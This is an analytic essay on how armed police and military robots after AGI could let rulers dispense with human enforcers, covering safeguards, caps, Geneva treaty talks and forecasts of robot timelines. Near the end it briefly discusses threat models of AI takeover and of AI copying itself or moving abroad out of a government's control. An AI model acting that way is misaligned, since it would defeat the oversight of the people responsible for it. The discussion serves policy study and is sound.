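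Armies already fight wars with soldiers who may refuse orders. In many legal systems, soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person. The US armed forces also generally turn away people with felony convictions, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as evidence that the law already keeps people considered untrustworthy out of such jobs. A robot that refused only obviously illegal orders would rarely refuse in battle. It might also be safer to own, since an enemy who stole a general's passwords could not order it to fire on the general's own capital.

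This reply works less well for machines than for people. If one soldier wrongly refuses an order, the soldier beside him may still carry it out, but ten thousand robots with identical software may all make the same mistake at once. An enemy who found out what triggers the mistake could stop a whole front. Using several suppliers would reduce this danger but not eliminate it.

The two sides may be closer than they seem, because the machines that most need to be able to refuse orders usually don't need to act fast. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, but it could hardly be used to close a parliament, so it could do without legal judgement. Machines that patrol streets, guard buildings or detain people are the ones a dictator would want, and they can usually wait a minute for a human decision. The hard cases are general-purpose robots that could do either job. For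 those, the army might have to accept some wrongful refusals in war to keep them from obeying a coup.

### What to build first

Some safeguards have to exist before AGI because they guard against dangers that don't require robots. These include the rules against helping a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and protection of AI models from tampering. Hidden loyalties in early systems could pass into the systems that later design the robots, and inspection at purchase might not reveal them. Legislatures also need technical staff and access to AI advice before AGI. Contracts are a practical place to start because governments are already buying AI, and Forethought thinks contracts are relatively easy to put in place.

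Divided command, multiple suppliers and shutdown switches have to be ready before the first armed robots enter service. Generals will find it easier to accept a rule requiring four approvals for a system they do not yet have than for one they have used freely for years. Small early deployments would also let testers check whether the robots obey a mock order to close the legislature, while human troops could still intervene if they did. A ruler might still remove these safeguards later, so adopting them does not guarantee that they will last.

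Detailed legal duties for AI outside government can wait, and so can most of the less important laws that agents might have to follow. Legislators can also put off deciding which side military robots should support when a region tries to secede, but they should settle this while there are still too few robots to determine the outcome. Davidson warned Filan that once a government has automated its army, it will have built in some answer to that question, whether or not anybody chose it.

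## The case for slowing police and military robots

Divided command, multiple suppliers and shutdown switches all have to exist before the first armed robots enter service. Governments can put these safeguards in place faster, or they can delay the robots. Delaying the robots would lengthen the window between AGI and robotic enforcement. Delaying AGI alone would shorten it, because robot makers would have more time to catch up.

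With extra time, people lose less by writing rules carefully. In the earlier illustration, people lost 0.9 of a year's concession by putting off an institution for a year when the window had a 10% chance of closing. If slower deployment cut that chance to 5%, they would lose only 0.45.

In the same illustration, people with more years of leverage left were readier to settle for a ruler's promise, so an extra year may only give everyone more time to put off safeguards.

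### A worry about obedience

The better-known case against autonomous weapons concerns war. Once a person has activated them, these weapons pick a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) sets out the main objections. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that commanders may be unable to predict or limit what such weapons do, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The UN human rights office is concerned about who would be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Many campaigners also argue, on grounds of dignity, that no machine should decide to end a human life.

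The political case starts instead from the fear that the machines will work well and obey orders. A robot that never mistook a passer-by for a gunman would overcome most of the objections based on the laws of war. It would also be much more useful to a dictator, who could use it against people in his own capital.

The two cases also differ on which machines matter. Critics of autonomous weapons mostly accept drones steered by a person, because the person chooses the target. On the political view, steered machines are dangerous too if a few hundred loyal operators can do the work of a division. A robot that only handcuffs people is also a problem on this view, while an automatic missile interceptor hardly is.

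Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, warned that dictators could use emotionless robots to crush their own people without fearing that their troops would turn on them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised the same danger in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and an open letter from AI researchers in 2015 listed subduing populations among the likely uses of autonomous weapons. This political argument is secondary in all three documents. Heyns did ask states to halt development and deployment nationally until they had agreed on rules, but he wanted the delay to give lawyers time to work. The idea of delaying robots so that rulers continue to need people is newer, and little has been written about it.

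Heyns also repeated a remark that robots do not stage coups, which counts against keeping human soldiers. Human armies have overthrown many elected governments, and a country that delays military robots keeps that risk. The case for delay depends on the belief that a few people commanding obedient machines would be worse, because nobody inside the force could later turn against them.

### Disarming the police

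On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill with robots in extreme cases. The department wanted the option of sending a robot with an explosive charge towards a violent suspect whom officers could not safely approach, and said it had no plans to fit robots with guns. Dallas police had killed a gunman this way in 2016 after he shot five officers dead. After a week of protests, the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

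The supervisors had a say because California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials for military-style equipment. Without that law, the department could have decided the matter itself, and most residents would never have heard of it.

San Francisco's police robots posed no danger to democracy, since the department had about a dozen working machines, mostly for bomb disposal, and an officer steered each one. The city's ban on armed robots matters to the case for delay because it came before the police had any to give up. A future chief who wants them will have to ask in public and win a vote before buying the machines and training people to use them.

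But the board changed its mind within a week and could change it again. The city's rule does not bind federal agents or the National Guard, and it covers only killing. A government could still break up demonstrations with robots that pin people down, spray gas or block streets, so a ban meant to keep the police dependent on human officers would have to cover all force against people.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs border and immigration enforcement, forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised directive now allows the department's chief AI officer to waive "any requirement" in it, including its prohibitions on certain uses. The officer has to consult colleagues, write down the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. The directive covers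 AI in general, and nobody has reported a waiver for arrests. Still, a ruler could quickly get around a prohibition like this by appointing an official willing to waive it.

### Keeping a person in the decision

Human authorisation, a rule that a person must approve each use of force by a machine, would keep in place some of the people whose refusal could matter, without stopping anyone from building robots. The number of people would depend on how often the machines need approval.

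Suppose that 100,000 robots police a country and that a person needs five minutes to judge each request for approval. On an ordinary day, each robot might ask once in an eight-hour shift. One approver could then handle 96 robots, so the regime would need about 1,040 approvers on duty, and it could find that many loyalists. During an uprising, each robot might ask every ten minutes, and one approver could handle only two. The regime would then need 50,000 approvers at once, nearly as many people as it would have needed to send into the streets.

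A rule requiring human approval for each use of force by robots would restrain a ruler most in a mass revolt, when he would most want to evade it. He could have approvers sign off on clearing a whole square instead of each use of force within it, or remove the requirement with a software update. A rule that only requires people to supervise the robots and step in if something goes wrong would restrain him much less, because the robots continue if the supervisors do nothing.

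US policy has never required a person to approve each shot. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires senior officials to review some new autonomous weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. A manufacturer could use that gap to argue that its robot needs no review.

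The directive is now under revision. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A memorandum he signed that month also called for an update to the directive, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian account of Washington Post reporting. Officials were still working on the update in the autumn. It is unlikely to make the rules stricter, given the order to speed up adoption.

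Some members of Congress have tried to turn the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, using much of a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The military would have to record how the machines selected targets and log failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Mark Kelly added a part to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

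These provisions would let an operator refuse an illegal order by stopping the machine, and a record of targets would make such an order harder to hide. But manual control would also let a commander take over a robot that had refused an unlawful order, which would defeat the design that advocates of law-following AI want. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals did. The testing rules might slow deployment, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office in charge of them by two-thirds.

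None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise, and party leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Both versions would lapse on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his language could return even if this bill fails.

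### Limits on numbers, and the money for them

A cap on the number of armed robots would delay robotic enforcement more reliably than a rule about who approves their shots, because a ruler who broke the cap would still have to build the robots. Suppose he needs 100,000, the law allows 5,000, and factories can make 20,000 a year. Building the other 95,000 would take four years and nine months. Lowering the cap to zero would add only three months. AGI might help manufacturers raise output to 200,000 a year, and building the 95,000 would then take less than six months.

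Factory capacity therefore matters far more than the exact ceiling on robots. A government that wanted a long delay would have to limit production lines, which would be much harder to justify because the same factories could supply the army in a war. Press accounts of the Senate bill and the Geneva negotiations mention no ceiling on either robots or factories.

Legislatures can get a similar result by withholding money. Since the end of September 2026 the Pentagon has been running on a stopgap law that bars new programmes and increases in production rates until 11 December. Congress passed the law because it had not agreed on a budget, not to lengthen the window, but the law shows that legislators can hold up a whole class of weapons without defining autonomy or taking a view on human judgment.

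There is heavy pressure to build more machines. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in a separate budget package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators included only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them in their regular spending bill, though some of the gap reflects a dispute over which bill should include the money.

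Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It would build and supply drones and robots for the whole military under a four-star officer. The command does not yet exist in law and needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The two officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support in the defence bill,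 although the Senate draft contains a similar robotics command.

The proposed command would speed up deployment and could also affect who controls the robots. Forethought's designs for a safe automated army divide authority among many officers or require approval from several people. Hegseth's plan would put the military's separate drone programmes under one headquarters. That headquarters might handle only purchasing and training, but the Senate's version would also give its command a role in operations. Legislators worried about coups could insist that the officer who buys the robots has no power to deploy them.

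Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy, such as testing or monitoring in use. The record so far is poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The principles, from a 2021 memorandum, are not binding, and in February the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But even basic checks on conditions need staff whom the Pentagon has not hired and, according to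 the auditors, is unlikely to hire.

Statutory conditions might work better, unless the executive ignores them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused to follow some directions in last year's defence law. Congress cannot force it to obey, so it has to rely on money, investigations and impeachment. This gives anyone who wants to slow the adoption of police and military robots a reason to prefer that Congress refuse to pay for them, rather than pay and attach conditions.

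### What robot makers have promised

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would, where possible, review how customers planned to use the robots. People online had for years imagined Boston Dynamics' robot dog carrying guns, so the company had a commercial reason for the pledge as well as an ethical one.

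A pledge like this delays robotic enforcement if only the signatories have good robots, because armies then have to develop their own or settle for worse ones. But it leaves military customers to companies that did not sign. Ghost Robotics, an American rival, had already shown a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade exhibition in 2021. Foundation, which also offers its Phantom humanoid to industry, is pursuing the armed work that the signatories declined.

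Makers also cannot control their robots after selling them. During a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, Chinese troops displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's, though the company has denied selling to the military. The signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They mainly worried that buyers would attach guns to commercial robots and frighten the public, which has little to do with preserving soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

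Software suppliers could refuse in the same way, and Anthropic's refusal led to an open dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. A state determined to get armed robots can pressure a supplier, replace it or change the law, so voluntary restraint would probably delay them by months or a few years.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could slow several countries at once. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure.

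In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, after the United States and Russia secured large changes. On the last day the two countries pressed for amendments for about 15 hours, in a closed room with the UN's cameras off. According to Adevărul, the negotiators removed requirements that the weapons behave predictably and safely, and that a person check any target identified by AI before an attack. The second requirement was the closest thing in the draft to human authorisation. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

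In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The convention's five-day review conference then met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiating a treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

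The states settled on two more years of work, during which the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The earliest date for an instrument is now 2028, and governments would still have to ratify it after that.

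Even a strong treaty might do little to address the political case for slowing these robots. Governments extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A new protocol could have a wider scope. If it did not, a government could sign it, comply fully and still use autonomous robots against demonstrators at home.

### Rivals, casualties and converted machines

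Governments give most weight to the objection that rivals will not wait. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the new command. A country that holds back its robots could lose a war to one that does not, and an occupying army would remove the defeated country's safeguards along with its government. Ukraine, for example, would not have been safer in 2026 if it had slowed its adoption of ground robots to protect its constitution.

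Governments could slow only the robots that could control a city, and build missile interceptors, naval drones and mine-clearing vehicles as fast as they like. This is only a partial answer, because coup plotters also have to defeat any troops who resist, and an attack drone built for a foreign war can destroy a loyal unit's vehicles just as well.

Rivals could also agree to slow down together, but each would want to check on the other. A limit on the number of robots would be easier to verify than the limits on autonomy that negotiators have discussed in Geneva. Inspectors can count large vehicles and visit factories, but whether a drone picks its own targets can depend on software that they will never see and that its owner could change overnight. Small drones, however, are almost as hard to count as software is to inspect.

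Robots also save soldiers' lives, and anyone who wants to slow them has to accept some responsibility for the deaths that follow. Drones let pilots attack without leaving the ground, and ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies through places where drivers would probably die. Most supply work needs no weapon, so a limit on armed robots would not stop it. But armed robots can also replace infantry in trench assaults. Delaying them would leave conscripts to make those assaults, and arguments about future coups are unlikely to convince those conscripts that the delay is justified.

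Slowing the adoption of armed robots would do much less harm in domestic policing than in war. Officers in most democracies rarely face a gunman whom they can neither reach nor wait out, and the Dallas killing became famous because it was so unusual. Police could keep unarmed robots for bomb disposal, searches and negotiation, which would still prevent many injuries. San Francisco's reversal may one day lead to an officer's death, but that has to be weighed against the risk of creating a force that can act without officers.

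Some critics object that restraint would bind democracies more than autocracies, because voters and courts can hold a democratic government to its rules, while Russia and China have strong incentives to build machines that don't question orders. At Geneva, however, democracies disagreed about binding rules. The United States and Israel opposed them, as did Russia, while others such as Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand proposed them.

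The objection also assumes that the purpose of restraint is to keep foreign countries in check. But the political case for restraint concerns people's safety from their own rulers, which depends mainly on their own country's security forces. If American police still need officers, Americans are still protected by the possibility that those officers will refuse orders, whatever the Chinese police buy. The objection does hold for people who live under autocrats. Their governments won't slow down to make repression harder, and restraint by other countries does almost nothing for them unless foreign companies also refuse to sell those governments robots.

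Converting civilian robots to armed use is the problem most likely to get worse. If a million humanoids work in a country's warehouses and homes, a cap of 5,000 armed robots does little to constrain a ruler who can seize the rest. In the earlier calculation, he had to wait nearly five years for factories to build the robots he lacked. With a large civilian fleet, he would wait only as long as it took to arm the robots, load new software and train them to use the weapons.

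Converting civilian robots for police or military use would still take people, such as mechanics to fit the weapons and engineers to bypass the manufacturers' locks, and some of them might refuse or reveal the work. A robot built to stack shelves might also be bad at police work. These obstacles would shrink as AGI took over the engineering. Legislators could require manufacturers to build civilian robots that are hard to arm, and could ban remote updates from any single source. They would have to act while there were few robots, because owners would resist replacing a million machines.

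### Slowing only the police

Most of these objections are weaker against a narrower proposal to leave armies alone and slow only the robots that police a country's own population. The rivalry objection loses most of its force, because no foreign power gains an advantage when another country's police have no armed robots. A democracy could adopt this policy without a treaty and drop it later if it proved foolish.

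The case for slowing police robots partly applies to military robots too, because soldiers and police are not always separate. The United States generally bars its army from enforcing civilian law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops to put down a rebellion. Many other countries have forces that do both jobs. Ukraine's National Guard, which belongs to the interior ministry, uses ground robots to fight the Russians. A ruler in such a country could use the army's robots at home without buying any for the police, in which case slowing police robots alone would have gained nothing.

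Police might also face an arms race. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. If gangs began using them, police would have a serious reason to want robots too. A rule that let police use robots against other machines, but never against people, would meet most of that need.

Closing the gap left by the army would require a rule that bars all government robots, whichever force they belong to, from using force against people at home. Forethought's tentative suggestion that AI weapons must not fire on a country's own citizens comes close to this. Such a rule would not restrict an army in a foreign war. But a ruler might delete a rule about robots' behaviour in a day, whereas a shortage of robots takes years to fix.

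Governments could make the rule slower to undo by controlling what the army's robots learn. A robot trained only on trenches and minefields cannot search a block of flats or make an arrest until someone collects the data and trains it to. If parliament refused to fund that training and had auditors check for it, a ruler who wanted to use the army at home would first have to run a visible training programme. AGI would shorten the programme, perhaps to weeks. Even so, the trainers, auditors and human police would have some warning, and there would still be enough human police to act on it.

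## The doubts: a window too short to use, or decades long

The cases for safeguards and for slower robot programmes both depend on the window between AGI and robotic enforcement being long enough to use and then closing. Some sceptics doubt that it will be long enough and others doubt that it will close, based on very different forecasts about robots.

### How long the lag might be

Four published estimates give an idea of the range. Each has a different start and end point, and none ends at robotic enforcement.

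The window would be shortest if the dangerous abilities arrived almost together, a possibility Forethought raised in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, expects a window nearly as short. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, sums up his view as a robot economy "in months" after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability).

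The other two come from *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an undated discussion in the magazine Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI. They debated what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives. He also estimates a lag closer to the window. He thinks AI could run a whole society, by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

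| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI automates research on software and hardware | AI has the abilities that help someone seize power, including control of robots | Possibly almost none |
| Kokotajlo, speaking to Rodriguez | Superintelligence | Robots do most of the economy's work | Months |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | Today | AI needs no humans at all | More likely than not under 10 years |
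| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | AI could run a society through human hands | Robots do everything people do, at reasonable cost | A decade or longer |

The forecasters disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and Cotra suspects that poor software, more than poor hardware, keeps them from being useful. If she is right, AGI could make existing machines useful, and the lag might be short. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. A robot can learn to dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and the human hand has a far better sense of touch than any machine. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, and better software will not stop parts such as elbow motors from wearing out.

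Kokotajlo accepts that making the robots will take longer than teaching them. He told Rodriguez that a company with superintelligence would buy car factories and convert them, because cars and robots probably use similar parts. At first it would hire millions of people, many of them unskilled, and coach them through each step by phone. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point is less optimistic about such conversions, because they require rearranging assembly lines, finding raw materials and hiring skilled tradespeople. Even Kokotajlo's forecast includes a period when millions of human workers could refuse to build the robots, although few of them would know who was going to use the machines.

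Some arithmetic suggests that robots could replace enforcers much earlier than they replace workers in the rest of the economy. Suppose that factories worldwide make 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and double their output every year, and that none wear out. The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, which matches Lee's guess that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to that many robots. But the total passes 100,000 in the fourth year, and a country that bought a tenth of the output each year would have 100,000 of its own in the seventh, enough for its government to replace 100,000 enforcers.

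Lee's worry about repairs also matters less when few robots are needed. He remarked that if AI needed only a thousand or so humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair or replace them. About that many would be needed for a coup plotter to hold a parliament, a palace and a television station for three days.

### Fewer people for each machine

Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups. Robots can reduce the number of people needed for such a force long before they replace everyone in it. In early 2026, battlefield robots still mostly needed one operator each, according to *Operators Become Supervisors* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who used to build military robots. If one person could run ten machines, or a hundred, a ruler would need to trust far fewer people.

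Suppose again that a regime needs the work of 100,000 enforcers and employs 120,000.

| Enforcers' work each person can do | Loyal people needed | Share of the 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 83% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

No ruler can count on 83% of a large force to follow any order. Many could find 8% who would, and almost any could find 1,000 such people among his relatives, people from his home region, and officers who would go to prison if he fell. A coup would take even fewer people. If three battalions have about 2,000 soldiers, 20 people who each did the work of 100 could replace them.

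The figure of a hundred has some experimental support. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme that tested swarms of robots at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that in the final exercise one "swarm commander" deployed 100 robots of different kinds on realistic missions. The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

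James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, describes this result more favorably in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He writes that DARPA found one human could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and that China then claimed 200 for one soldier. Adams said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, that the overloads lasted three to five minutes. If the 97 percent means time without overload, the remaining time in a three-hour mission is about five minutes, enough for only one overload, which is hard to reconcile with "frequently".

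Adams also explained to Oregon State University how one person could manage so many vehicles. The commander used a virtual reality display to pick a prepared "play" from a list, as a quarterback does, adjust it slightly and send it to many vehicles at once, without steering any of them. The commander's workload rose while adjusting a play and dropped once the vehicles had it. Most of the vehicles were drones, which flew between buildings to gather information and sometimes lost contact.

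None of the drones in this experiment searched a flat or arrested anyone, so a hundred of them did not do the work of a hundred police officers. Their batteries also lasted only about 20 minutes. The team's software sent out a replacement when a drone ran low, but people still changed the batteries. Keeping 100 drones in the air would take 300 battery changes an hour, which would occupy ten people if each change took two minutes. With the commander, that makes 11 people, or about nine drones each. At that ratio, a force of 100,000 drones would need 11,000 people, close to the middle row of the table. A machine that swapped batteries would replace most of these people, and designing one should not require AGI.

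Automation might also remove the need for officers. Another guest told Rodriguez that armies are structured as they are largely because one commander cannot give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers, and that swarms of robots could organise themselves differently. The junior officers whom Forethought hopes to keep in an automated army would then serve only as a safeguard, and the military would be under pressure to cut them.

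Lacey thinks war will supply that pressure. He argues that in a war between forces run by AGI, the side that lets humans intervene will lose, because fighting will move faster than people can think. Officers would write the plan beforehand, perhaps tens of thousands of pages, and giving it to the machines would be the last order any human gives. An officer could refuse to help write the plan, but nobody could refuse anything once the fighting had begun. Demonstrators do not move at that speed, so the argument gives a government no reason to automate its riot police in this way, but the government would still have its automated army during riots.

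Civilian robots may also shorten the window. The think tank RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) claims that a software update could turn warehouse robots into guards or combat support with "no mobilization lag". Conversion would require weapons and suitable mechanics, so this is more plausible for guarding a gate than for storming a building.

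How soon the window closes depends partly on how willing a ruler is to kill his own people. Killing from the air is much easier for a machine than arresting people in their homes, and Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine already makes eight million drones a year. A ruler who was ready to kill protesters in large numbers might need little from AGI beyond reliable software to replace the drone pilots. The window for safeguards could then be very short. It would last longer under a ruler who wanted his people alive and at work, because he would still need police officers.

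If the lag lasts only months, no legislature will write good rules within it. That is a strong objection to any plan that waits for AGI before starting, but a weak one to safeguards that governments could adopt now. RAND researchers who studied AGI combined with agile, dexterous robots found no straightforward regulation that would limit the dangerous combinations without also holding back innovation, but they still urged governments to act before the technology is in full use. Even if the lag is long, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office without any robots.

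### Why rulers may need people for decades

Lee bases his long forecast on his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered students' lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, though they needed no great technical breakthrough. He blames some mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. He learned a similar lesson from self-driving cars, because Waymo's software handled 99% of cases a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take.

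Lee expects the same pattern across the economy. Specialised machines will do 95% or 99% of a job, and companies will hire people for the rest because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Those people also have to be in the right places. If a mine in Chile breaks down in a way its machines can't handle, somebody has to be there. Some knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again.

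Cotra answers the point about knowledge by arguing that companies will train AI on those tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She agrees that AI depends on a great many people today, and guesses tens of millions. She wants researchers to track the number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing collaborators could be enough for an AI takeover. Lee doubts that thousands could ever keep such an economy going and thinks the true number is at least in the millions.

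Even if Lee is right about the economy, people may lose their leverage over a ruler sooner than he expects, because a ruler can depend on workers without depending on human enforcers. Miners can strike, but a government with obedient police robots can arrest the strikers and force the others back to work. Forced labour has a long history, but it has always required human guards, whom robots could replace. Lee hopes that people would not put up with a society in which an AI told them what to do through an earpiece, but whether they could refuse would depend on whether humans or robots enforced the orders.

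Workers with rare skills would be in a better position, since guards can force a man to dig more easily than they can force an engineer to find a fault. But AI that can coach an unskilled person through a repair would weaken engineers too. It could also weaken the police before robots took over their work, because a ruler could replace experienced officers who objected to his orders with loyal beginners guided by AI.

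The case for hurrying is weaker if the window is likely to last decades. In the earlier illustration, people who put off an institution for a year lost nine times the chance that the window would close in that year. If the window were as likely as not to close within ten years, that yearly chance would be about 7%, and they would lose about 0.6 of a year's concession by waiting a year. If it had a 10% chance of closing within 20 years, the most that Lee allows for self-sufficient AI, the yearly chance would be about 0.5% and the loss about 0.05. With a loss that small, it would usually be better to spend another year improving the rules. But Lee's odds are for a much more demanding threshold than robotic enforcement, so the 0.5% and 0.05 figures are too low for the window itself.

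### Holding a country that does not consent

A ruler might also still need people's consent once he no longer needs their labour. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that defeating an army is easier than occupying the country afterwards. A modern economy yields little to a government its population considers illegitimate, and insurgents can choose which part of it to attack. A protest movement can force a government into the same kind of occupation at home. The commenter thinks governments lose such struggles between 5 and 20 percent of the time, often enough to make them offer concessions.

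At those odds, a government that fought three of these struggles would have a 14% to 49% chance of losing at least one, if the outcomes were independent. But the commenter gives no source for the range, and it presumably describes governments whose soldiers could desert. Robots would remove that way of losing, so past odds are a poor guide to the chances of a regime that no longer needed soldiers.

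An opposing commenter in the discussion replies that robots will let rulers hold power without being popular. A ruler who can guard a mine with machines, and use the metal to build more machines, has less need to persuade anyone. The first commenter accepts this only for a ruler willing to kill or expel a hostile population, and a third participant says the disagreement depends on this willingness.

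Many rulers have been willing to kill or exile a population, but the prospect of losing its taxes and labor has often restrained them. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest while Lee's forecast holds and the economy still needs millions of people. Once machines did most of the work, a ruler would lose much less by killing or exiling the people of a province. Legitimacy and the need for labor would then fail together as reasons to expect rulers to keep depending on their people.

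Military opinion gives the legitimacy argument some support. Lacey expects AGI to run the opening battles of future wars, but he still thinks that holding territory will take soldiers on the ground, because both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and AI may fail in situations outside its training. He has foreign wars in mind, though, and a ruler who controls his own country's roads, police stations and power grid already has much of the control that an invading army would have to win.

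### Whether an autocrat can trust machines

Another commenter expects highly centralised rule to break down even with AI. Subordinates flatter the ruler until he loses touch with reality, talented people leave or stop thinking for themselves, and he eventually dies and needs a successor. He also has to delegate, which creates subordinates strong enough to pursue their own aims. The commenter concedes that such a regime could commit great atrocities before it collapsed.

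*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) applies a similar doubt to the machines themselves. Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autocracies control people through threats and inspiration, and that neither works on AI. A government cannot imprison a piece of software or frighten it into a confession, and the software can copy itself or move abroad. It also has no sense of honour or sacrifice, so what he calls "machine loyalty" will in human terms be "no loyalty at all". He expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly for this reason and partly because it will leave many of their citizens unemployed and angry.

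The argument is sound about robots' motives but shows less about their behaviour. A lock keeps burglars out without feeling loyalty to the homeowner. An autocrat needs robots that reliably do what he tells them, and whether they do depends on engineering. Veitch assumes that autonomous systems will develop in unpredictable ways that nobody can correct. They may, but if developers learn to make AI do what its owner wants, a robot would be more useful to a dictator than a human enforcer because it has no conscience and no family in the crowd.

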